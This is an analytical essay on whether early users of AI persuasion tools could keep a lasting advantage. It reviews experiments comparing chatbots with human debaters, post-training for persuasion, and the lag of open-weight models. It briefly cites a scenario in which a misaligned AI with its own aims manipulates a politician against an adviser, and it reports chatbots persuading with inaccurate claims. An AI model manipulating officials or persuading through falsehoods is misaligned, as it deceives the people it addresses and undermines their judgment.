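# Could the first users of advanced AI gain a lasting advantage in persuasion?

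## The claim and the conditions it depends on

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. The tools include programs that test advertisements against one another and algorithms that choose what appears in a news feed. Since the early 2020s, they have also included chatbots. These run on large language models, which are statistical systems that learn from huge amounts of text how to hold a written conversation on almost any subject. A campaign can instruct a chatbot to argue for a policy, and the chatbot will answer a voter's objections one at a time for as long as the voter wants to continue.

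Some person, campaign, company or state will be an early adopter of each new capability of this kind, using it before its rivals do. The claim is that an early adopter could shape what the public believes or what officials decide, and could keep that influence after its rivals have equally good tools. A head start in almost any technology is useful while it lasts, but most head starts end, so lasting influence is the hardest part of the claim to establish.

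### How researchers measure a change of opinion

In the standard experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rate the statement again. Researchers randomly assign other participants to a control group, which has no such conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp). Without the control group, researchers would count any change caused by answering the same question twice as persuasion.

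*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 76,977 British adults. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, which also removes any effect of simply chatting with an AI.

A persuasion edge is how much more a user of the tool shifts opinion per contact than a rival without it, so measuring it requires a comparison with what the rival would have done, not just with a control group. In the 2026 experiments, elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 pp over the control group, and AI raised it by a further 4.6 pp. The edge is therefore 4.6 pp if the rival would have hired skilled debaters, and the full 12.9 pp if the rival would have sent nobody. Points of agreement are also not the same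 as votes, since someone who moves from 20 to 35 on the scale still opposes the policy.

Post-training is further training of a finished language model for a particular purpose, such as being more persuasive. In one version, a second model learns from past conversations to predict which of a dozen possible replies will be most persuasive, and the chatbot sends that reply. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded from their 2025 tests of such methods that powerful actors with privileged access to the best post-training could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion. But they also found that a fairly simple version of the technique made a small open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run) at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

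### A temporary edge, a lasting advantage, permanent control

People defend claims of very different strength under the same heading, and it helps to keep them apart.

A temporary edge lasts only until rivals have equally good tools, but it can still have large effects. If a referendum is held before then, the side with the better tool may win it, and the result stands even if opinion later changes.

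An early adopter has a lasting advantage if, after rivals have caught up, it still has more supporters, money or data than it would have had if everyone had started on the same day. Rivals might wear this advantage down over years, or even decades.

Permanent control means that rivals cannot undo the early adopter's position, even by accepting the greatest losses they could bear. It is the extreme case of lock-in, in which an early advantage sustains itself and is very hard for others to reverse. Claims of permanent control rarely rest on persuasion alone. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* lists persuasion beside surveillance and control technologies as something that could let small groups or authoritarian leaders entrench their rule. Someone who already controls the police and the courts needs persuasion less than someone who would have to use it to gain that control.

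Researchers can now fairly easily produce laboratory evidence of a temporary edge, but the stronger claims require several further assumptions. Much of the disagreement about AI and persuasion arises because people accept or reject those assumptions without saying so.

### Persuading the public and persuading the few who decide

Persuasion can work on millions of people or on a handful, and the two cases differ in almost every respect that matters here.

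Mass opinion matters because governments need some consent. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) assumes that elites in a democracy can carry out a policy only if enough people support it, and argues that cheap AI persuasion lets elites partly choose public preferences instead of taking them as given. An early adopter trying to persuade the public needs a great many contacts, each of which may move a person only slightly. Because the effects are averages over many people, experiments can measure them.

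Persuading a minister, a judge or a chief executive depends on access to them, or to the software that drafts their briefings, and hardly at all on the number of contacts. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the example of an AI that sets out to convince a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. That AI has its own aims, but a human user could give a chatbot the same task. A case with one politician and one adviser has no control group, so evidence from survey participants is a poor guide here and could overstate or understate the effect. Officials have staff who check claims and opponents who want them to be wrong, but they also have very little time.

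How long the persuasion lasts also matters less with officials. A voter has to stay persuaded until polling day, but an official only has to stay persuaded until they sign the contract or appointment, which remains in effect even if they later change their mind.

Better information can give an early adopter much the same advantage as better rhetoric. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues that, if AI advice becomes powerful enough, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get it at about the same time, so that each can check the others. An opposition party that received the tool two years late would spend those years arguing against a government that forecasts better and finds the weak points in every counter-proposal first.

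The two routes can also combine. An interview with Rose Hadshar by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on large global problems, opens with a scenario in which voters grow rich and content while a small group of oligarchs decides American foreign policy and investment and shapes people's ideological commitments. In that scenario, the public barely notices these decisions and has little reason to resist them.

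### Where the argument comes from

Daniel Kokotajlo made an early form of the argument in *Persuasion Tools*, a 2020 Center on Long-Term Risk post that he labelled as speculation. Besides chatbots, his examples included software that analyses audiences to refine propaganda, and a "coach" that follows a conversation and tells a human persuader what to say next.

He pictured ideological groups competing for followers, using the new tools to keep their members and win new ones. If all the groups had equally powerful tools, the balance between them might not change. He thought it more realistic that the tools would be unevenly distributed, which would likely lead quickly to fewer and more powerful ideologies, with fewer internal splits. Larger groups' advantage would grow because they have more money and data to improve their tools, and the tools get better as more people use them.

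Kokotajlo thought persuasion tools would probably improve slowly, without a sudden leap, and that defences would improve too. He expected societies to become worse at reasoning together, but not massively worse. He gave a 5% chance that this problem would turn out to be more important than AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. He thought small gains could still matter, since a coach that made a persuader's requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a large change in practice.

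These two halves are harder to reconcile than they first appear. For slow improvements in technology to consolidate ideologies rapidly, the loop in which members provide data and data improves the tools has to outpace the defences. Kokotajlo did not estimate how strong this loop is. He also later softened his conclusion. When a reader suggested that the number of ideologies might stay about the same while each became harder to leave, he conceded that he may have been wrong to stress the number.

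The loop also depends on who keeps the data. A party that rents its chatbot may be giving the supplier its conversation logs as well as its fees, which would improve the supplier's tools without extending the party's lead. Hackenburg and colleagues raised a related possibility in 2026: if both sides of a contest have the most capable systems, power could shift to the companies that build them, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. This could happen even if all users had equal access. The researchers also suggested that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer opponents.

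Beth Barnes, in a 2021 essay that drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, was more doubtful than Kokotajlo about the power of existing techniques. She wrote that the evidence for them was mixed and that nobody had found an easy way to influence people at scale. She also argued from evolution that people would have fared badly if any stranger could talk them into important actions, so brief contact with an untrusted party should not usually change what they do.

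On Barnes's account, people do change their views through time spent with someone they trust. Friends and partners probably influence a person's views far more than any advertisement, but no campaign can employ a friend for every voter. AI removes that limit. The argument does not require a chatbot to talk better than a gifted human. Barnes's example of a "moderately competent" persuader was a companion program. After some months, about half of its users would have formed an emotional bond with it, and it would affect their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner. Whoever controlled the program would control that influence. AI personal assistants, tutors and therapists would offer similar opportunities to influence users.

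However, people first have to adopt companions and assistants, and time spent with them accumulates slowly. Barnes expected these technologies to take several years to spread and have an impact. She concluded that the danger mattered only if overall AI progress was gradual enough to allow for those years before far more capable systems arrived and raised larger problems. She thought the threat was perhaps a tenth the size of the standard worry about AI systems escaping human control, but still large enough to justify work on it.

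Kokotajlo argues that early adopters gain an advantage through better tools and more data, while Barnes argues that they gain it through long relationships with their audience. A rival who later gets an equally good chatbot would not get those relationships with it. Barnes's mechanism is therefore more likely to produce a lasting advantage, though it is also slower to build.

### Five conditions

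For an early start in AI persuasion to leave a lasting advantage, five things have to be true at once.

1. The tool has to give its user a persuasion edge over what rivals can do without it. An effect that a competent human campaigner could match is no edge, unless the AI delivers it to people whom the campaigner could never have afforded to reach.
2. There has to be some lead time, the period between the early adopter's first effective use of the tool and its rivals' effective use of an equal one. A licence that nobody in the rival's office knows how to use does not end the lead. Lead time is longest under exclusive access, when only a few people can use the most capable systems.
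3. The early adopter needs reach: the number of people, or of decision-makers, who actually receive its messages and attend to them. *Believe Me*, a commentary on the 2026 experiments, treats this as the decisive point, since in many ways everybody already has the technology and the scarce thing is the "last mile" that connects communities to information.
4. The changed opinions need persistence, which is the share of the change that remains after a stated time. Here counter-persuasion comes in as well, because rivals who catch up will argue the opposite case to the same people.
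5. Before the opinions fade, the early adopter has to turn them into something that does not fade with them, such as an office, a law, a membership list or control of a channel.

The first four conditions multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool shifts agreement by 5 percentage points more per conversation than a rival's methods do, that the early adopter talks with one voter in ten before the rival catches up, and that a third of the shift lasts until then. The average gain across the electorate is 5 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.17 percentage points. Doubling the tool's edge would double this gain, but it would still be small. Talking with half the electorate instead of a tenth would multiply it by five, which is one reason to consider reach before being impressed by a laboratory effect.

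Whether a gain in persuasion becomes a lasting advantage may depend on a threshold. A gain of 0.17 percentage points may decide a very close election but won't change the result of a lopsided one. An advantage can also become durable within public opinion itself. Kunievsky models rival elites who alternate in power and finds that each may try to push the public into "semi-lock" regions, where opinion is so one-sided that the other would find it expensive to overturn.

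Persuading officials can meet the conditions with far fewer people. One adviser's assistant may provide all the reach needed, and a decision is already durable.

### Why the claim needs two speeds

The conditions on reach and lead time together require messages to spread to the audience quickly and the tools to spread to rivals slowly. If both spread quickly, rivals are responding before the early adopter has reached many people. If both spread slowly, the early adopter has a better tool for years but can reach hardly anyone with it, and rivals have the tool too by the time the early adopter can reach a large audience.

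A campaign that can hold serious conversations with 2% of voters each month could reach 12% of them with a six-month lead and, in principle, 72% with a three-year lead. But by the end of those three years, the earliest conversations would be three years old, and much of their effect might be gone. A longer lead therefore adds less than it seems to, unless the campaign keeps talking to the same people, in which case it reaches fewer new voters.

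Whether the slow spread of AI gives its first users a lasting advantage depends on who is slow to adopt it. If political organisations are slow, because they buy software reluctantly and fear embarrassment, the first one to overcome its reluctance gets a long lead over its rivals. But it can make little use of that lead if the public is slow too, because people do not want a machine to discuss politics with them or choose their news. Some causes have both effects. A law against automated political messages, for instance, would hold back rivals but also limit the early adopter's reach.

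Barnes's estimate of several years is most naturally read as the time the public would need to take up AI companions and assistants before anyone could persuade them that way. Five years later, Hackenburg and colleagues report that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a good part of that wait is over. But those people are customers of the companies that run the chatbots. A campaign with a better persuasion model still has to reach voters through text messages, social media or an app they have a reason to open. The supplier can change what its model tells all of its users with one update, while a challenger would have to build both a model and an audience. It is therefore easier for a supplier to outpace its rivals than it is for the campaigns and parties that people usually imagine as the early adopters.

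Delay also helps whoever is building defences. Barnes thought the race between defences and persuasive systems probably had a point of no return. Assistants that track the truth can filter out much of the manipulation if people come to rely on them before strongly persuasive systems are common. But if the persuasive systems become common first, the people who control them could manipulate any later effort to certify honest AI for their own benefit.

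## How much more persuasive AI makes its user

Researchers have measured the persuasion edge better than the other four conditions because they can test it with paid volunteers in a single sitting. The most direct test is a set of four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, published in June 2026 and later revised. They compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, from ordinary people to champion debaters. This resembles a campaign with the new tool facing a rival that has only staff and volunteers.

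### AI against skilled people

The experiments consisted of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the four experiments measured how much typed conversations, with a median length of 14 minutes, changed people's opinions on British policy. Participants talked to a randomly assigned partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The AI partners were leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all instructed to argue from facts and evidence.

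The researchers took care to give the human side a fair chance. Besides 132 ordinary crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay), they used the top 87 performers from a three-week knockout tournament among 1,154 such workers. They also hired 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies everyone would argue about and received pay for about eight hours of preparation. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone but the ordinary crowd workers competed for a top prize of £1,000.

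The table gives each group's effect on agreement, in percentage points over the control group, and how far AI exceeded it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers also estimated an effect for each person in the first two experiments, since an average can hide a few unusually persuasive people. The highest estimate, for a debater who had received extra coaching, was 9.9 points, 4 points below AI's average. AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

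These figures apply to typed conversation between strangers, and the rules may have favoured AI somewhat. People could not type while they waited for a reply. The researchers also blocked copying and pasting to stop people passing off a chatbot's answers as their own, but a real campaign would have its best paragraphs ready to paste. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the rules may have slowed the humans down, and that people might do better by voice, on video or in person.

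### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

A rival without the tool might still learn from it, as board game players have learned from programs that beat them. To test this, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching program. The debaters could talk with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

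They came back writing messages that were 19% longer, with 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance. AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 differs from the 4.6 in the table because it uses only AI's results from the first experiment.)

In the same experiment, some participants talked with an AI restricted to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. The debaters' messages had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. Under these restrictions, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

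In messages of about 50 words, some of the best models then available argued only about as well as a coached debater. This is evidence against the view that AI has a special gift for reading or manipulating people. A campaign that switches from people to AI seems to gain mostly the ability to say more in each conversation.

### How speed turns into persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's lead to its speed, which lets it make more claims and so change opinions more. At 294 words a reply, AI writes roughly 1,900 words in a conversation of six or seven replies, while a coached debater writes fewer than 300.

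More text can hold more checkable claims, meaning statements that someone could look up to see whether they are true. AI at full speed made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. The more claims a persuader made, the further opinions moved. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they no longer found a reliable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

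Participants' ratings of their partners fit this account. When AI had to slow down, its ratings for strength of argument and for how much people learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Its ratings for how well it understood people and how enjoyable it was to talk to fell by only about half as much.

The evidence that the AI's speed affects persuasion is stronger than the evidence that the number of claims does. People were randomly assigned to talk with the slowed AI, so the effect of speed is an experimental result. But nobody assigned persuaders a number of claims to make, so something else that accompanies making many claims may explain part of the apparent effect. It is also unclear why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about, or people might take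 a long list as a sign of a strong case.

The debaters' 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 extra claims, which implies that even after coaching they made only four or five per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. The debaters' claims were therefore more persuasive on average, and the full-speed AI outperformed them because it made so many.

Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was barely correlated with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

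In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a large model told to use fabricated information made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims than a source of persuasiveness. An early adopter that doesn't check its facts therefore loses little persuasiveness within the conversation, but neither does a rival that checks them, provided it can find enough true things to say.

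### Asking for money

Moving a slider on a screen costs participants nothing, so Hackenburg and colleagues used real money in their fourth experiment. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6.

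This time, the researchers told the AI to focus on what a donation would concretely achieve. They did so because several of them had found in earlier work that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to take political action, and that a model's effect on attitudes may not predict its effect on behaviour.

The canvassers increased the share of the bonus that people donated by 6.6 percentage points over the control group, or about 7 pence per person. AI increased it by 21.3 points, about three times as much. It persuaded somewhat more people to give, but the larger difference was in how much each donor gave.

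This is better evidence than a change on an opinion scale, because the money was real and the canvassers were working for a cause they knew well. But participants were giving away a small sum the researchers had just given them. The researchers say the results may differ for votes and for large or regular donations, which a campaign would want most.

### Whether a better model than a rival's matters

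In all of these comparisons, the rival has no AI. Any modern chatbot can write a few hundred words almost instantly, so a rival with even a mediocre one already has much of the speed that beat the debaters. To keep an edge over that rival, an early adopter needs a chatbot that is more persuasive than other chatbots.

Hackenburg and colleagues addressed this more directly in large British experiments published in *Science* in December 2025. They tested 19 models on 707 political positions and estimated how much each of four factors added to the effect on agreement.

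**Model scale.** Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points, but the pattern was clear only among open-weight models that the researchers had given identical further training. Among commercial models, they found no reliable gain from more training computation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), though both are probably much larger.

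An earlier study of single written messages, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), also found little benefit from model size. It tested 24 models on nearly 26,000 people, and the leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' slight advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic, which small models have since become better at.

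**Post-training.** The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size and differ mainly in OpenAI's post-training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points. Their own best post-training method, in which a second model picks each reply, added 2.3 points to open-weight models but only 0.6 to commercial ones. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added almost nothing.

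**Prompting.** A prompt is the written instruction a chatbot receives before the conversation. Models told to "Be as persuasive as you can" moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some methods that human campaigners regard highly did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive, including moral reframing (recasting an argument to fit the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's own experiences).

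Personalising messages by giving the model information about the listener added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The small effect of personalisation matters for Kokotajlo's argument that larger groups would pull ahead because they hold more data. A file on every voter appears to add less than half a point to the effect of each conversation. Records of which replies changed people's minds are more valuable, since the reply-picking method learned from such records of 56,283 conversations. A campaign can collect them only by holding the conversations and measuring opinion afterwards.

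The same requirement qualifies the finding that a small open-weight model could match a much larger commercial one. Hackenburg and colleagues report in the preprint that the reply-picking method raised a Llama model, small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9.

However, the small model matched the older GPT-4o, at 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version was still almost 3 points ahead. The small model also relied on a large one, a version of GPT-4o, to pick its replies. Someone who wanted to repeat this without a commercial model would need another model to pick the replies, and conversations to train it on. The researchers kept most transcripts from their 2026 experiments private, partly because others could use them to train persuasion models.

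Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect of 15.9 points for a persuader who combines the best model, prompt, post-training and personalisation, against 9.4 for the average combination they tested. That 6.5-point difference is larger than AI's 4.6-point lead over elite debaters, so skill in using AI could matter about as much as having it.

But the average includes some very small models and some poor prompts. A competent rival that rented the March 2025 GPT-4o would have started from nearly 12 points, leaving an advantage of about 4 points. The most persuasive combination also made inaccurate claims more often (30% of its claims, compared with 16% on average).

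### The case for general capability

If post-training for persuasion matters most, early adopters with secret methods and good data are the most likely to gain an advantage. If persuasiveness instead improves with general capability, the advantage goes to whoever gets the newest general-purpose model first. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) argue in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive.

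Two experiments with 19,145 Americans measured the share of people who supported a policy. The British figures measure points of agreement instead, so the two sets are not comparable. In August 2025, four chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. They raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate making the same case. On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted support by 13.6 points. A campaign advertisement that the same researchers had tested in an earlier study would have shifted it by an estimated 5.9 points.

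An earlier study, using an older Claude model, found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Chen and his co-authors infer that models have become more persuasive because they have become more capable.

In November 2025 they tested Grok 4 again, alongside newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with each model arguing against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by an average of 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error are wide, but the choice of model does matter, since the order was much the same as in August and the gap between Claude and Grok was clear on the minimum wage alone (16.7 points against 10.7).

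It is less clear that general capability explains the order. The experiments compare products from companies that train their models differently, and nobody varied capability alone. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models, even though it scored about 51% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge. That was about twice the score of a leading OpenAI model released three months earlier, and the paper cites Grok 4's score as evidence of how fast models are improving.

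Prompts made as much difference as the choice of company. GPT-5 shifted support by 20.4 points with a plain instruction to persuade, but by only 11.0 with the facts-and-evidence prompt from the British experiments. Claude did slightly better with that prompt than without it. A campaign using GPT-5 would therefore have matched one using Claude if it gave the plain instruction, but would have lost almost half its effect if it followed the British researchers' advice.

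Chen and colleagues also had a model rate the tactics used in 4,790 conversations. Giving explicit sources and numbers was not associated with opinion change, while urging the listener to do something, such as sign a petition, had the strongest association. This is hard to reconcile with the claim-counting account, but these are correlations, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already seems to be changing their mind.

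Conversation length may explain part of the disagreement. The chatbots in the second American experiment wrote about 750 words per conversation, well under half of what AI wrote in the 2026 British ones, so they had less opportunity to persuade through sheer quantity.

### Candidates and elections

Election campaigns mostly want support for a candidate, which seems harder to win than agreement with a policy. In a *Nature* paper published alongside the *Science* one, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues reported experiments on the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The American sample had 2,306 people, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Scientific American reports about 1,500 participants in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

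*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both papers, reports that conversations in the United States moved support by around 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The effect was larger among people who initially supported the other side. Trump supporters who talked with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved towards her by almost 4 points, and supporters of the opposing side in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10, according to an AFP article in Vanguard. About one participant in 25 changed their voting intention in the United States, and about one in ten did in the other two countries.

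Vargiu and Nai estimate that advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than 1 percentage point. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that a short chat was about four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent American presidential elections. An early adopter would then have an edge of roughly 2 points over a rival that only advertises, among American voters who agree to talk. This estimate doesn't account for how many would agree outside a paid survey.

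Opinion moved most, by more than 10 points, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. By 2024, Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, but most had probably never thought much about the law on psychedelics. If that is why the results differ, AI gives its user the biggest edge in contests that get little attention, such as referendums on technical questions and elections for minor offices.

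The persuasive advantage from AI may also depend on which side uses it. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. In the American policy experiments, Chen and colleagues found that every model moved people further towards the Democratic position than towards the Republican one. But the chatbots argued for the Democratic position with people who started out on the right, and for the Republican position with people who started out on the left, so the models may have argued both sides equally well to a right-leaning audience that was easier to persuade.

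### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

If better models kept producing larger effects, the user of the newest one could keep pulling ahead. Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, doubts that people are so easy to persuade. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that human communication could not have lasted if speakers could routinely fool their listeners, because the listeners would have done better to stop listening.

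Mercier argues that people evolved to be selective about what they believe. They compare a message with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead them. If they find no reason to trust it, they mostly disregard it. He cites the poor record of propaganda, advertising and election campaigns, which he thinks succeed mainly by telling people what they were already inclined to believe. Barnes's doubts about brief contact with strangers rest on similar reasoning.

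The experiments seem at first to contradict his view that people guard against untrusted sources. Nature Asia notes that participants in the election studies knew an AI would try to persuade them. That should have put them on guard, but the AI still shifted their views. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite separate research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

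But Mercier thinks good arguments can lead people to accept a conclusion from someone they have no particular reason to trust, and several of the results fit this. In the British experiments, facts and evidence persuaded people more than storytelling or appeals to their values did. Myers and Rosenbluth report that when Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to argue without facts, the effect fell by about half in one trial, though Chen and his co-authors object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

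The inaccurate claims are harder to reconcile with his view, because vigilant listeners should have caught more of them. Mercier could answer that people can only check a claim against what they know, and that few voters know the relevant statistics. Checking also takes time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of objections, which would be another reason why the slowed AI was less persuasive. The participants also had little to lose by being wrong. A person deciding on a mortgage or an operation would probably check more carefully, but these experiments did not test such decisions.

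None of these studies has found a ceiling either. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 preprint mentions theories of communication that propose "hard psychological limits" to how far people can be persuaded, but its data show only that gains from scale are slow. David Rand, a senior author of both December 2025 papers, told AFP that the upper limit was a question for further work.

One comparison suggests that AI's persuasiveness may be levelling off. The models in the 2026 experiments moved opinion by about 13 points, less than the maximum of 15.9 that the researchers had estimated for models up to a year older. However, the issues, control groups and instructions were different, and the newer models had no extra training in persuasion.

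A ceiling on persuasiveness would matter most in a contest between two users of AI. Near the ceiling, a campaign using last year's model would be almost as persuasive as one using this year's, while a campaign that relied on human debaters would still be 4 or 5 points behind.

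## How soon rivals obtain the same tools

To end an early adopter's lead, rivals need a model as capable as its own, people who know how to campaign with it, and permission from both the supplier and the law. The early adopter needs time to prepare too, which shortens its lead:

lead time = rival's wait for access + rival's preparation time − early adopter's preparation time

The wait for access is the time between the day the early adopter may first use the tool and the day its rival may. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign gets a model four months before its rival and then spends eight months learning what works. If the rival can copy the results and needs only three months, it is ready in month seven, a month before the first campaign. If the rival instead needs 28 months to reorganise itself, the first campaign's lead is 24 months, even though the wait for the model is still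 four months.

### Access to an equally good model

Rivals can usually use the same model as soon as it is released, because the large AI companies sell most of their new models to any paying customer. If one company turns a campaign away, another may have a model that is just as good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between 5 February and 8 April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each released a model that scored between 155 and 157.

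Open-weight models matter when every supplier refuses, or when a campaign wants to retrain a model for persuasion in private. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. (A closed model is one whose developer keeps the parameters and lets customers use it only through the developer's own service.)

This kind of lag is the time since a closed model first performed as well as the open one. The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi was about five months behind. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. A rival using Kimi could now do what the early adopter had done in the autumn, but the early adopter once again had a better model.

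A rival that depends on open-weight models can stay behind indefinitely, even if it waits only a few months for each one. According to Epoch AI's figures, the average gap in 2026 was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The length of the lag also depends on the test. Researchers have used different tests to compare GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests of overall capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking skills. The institute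 tested the model on short, separate tasks and on long simulated attacks against a whole network.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

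The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. But AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. The Decoder later reported that Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model than GLM-5.2, was still far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks.

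Nearly all the recent estimates of the lag fall between 3 and 7 months. They show no steady trend, though the newer figures are at the longer end. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of about 3 months for general capability in October 2025, about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning in September 2026, and 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks in October 2026.

None of these tests measures persuasion, and AISI says that its cyber results support no inference about other capabilities. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in training computation raises the persuasive effect of open-weight models by 1.6 points of agreement. As a rough guide, if the computation behind the best models grows fivefold a year, a model four months behind would be about 0.4 points less persuasive. One 24 months behind would be about 2.2 points less persuasive,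 which is less than half of AI's lead over elite debaters.

The calculation leaves out post-training, which mattered more than scale in the same experiments. A secret training method could keep an early adopter ahead until rivals found an equally good one and held enough conversations to train with it. The lag of open-weight models is a poor guide to how long that would take.

Price should barely delay a rival. AISI calculated that one of its long cyber tests, at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 at advertised prices. The same test cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. A campaign that wants to run a model on an ordinary computer has to wait longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models within a year.

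### The skill and organisation to use it

Economists have measured how slowly technologies spread, mostly between countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, though they adopted newer ones faster. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended this work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and separately measured when a technology arrives and how much people use it once they have it.

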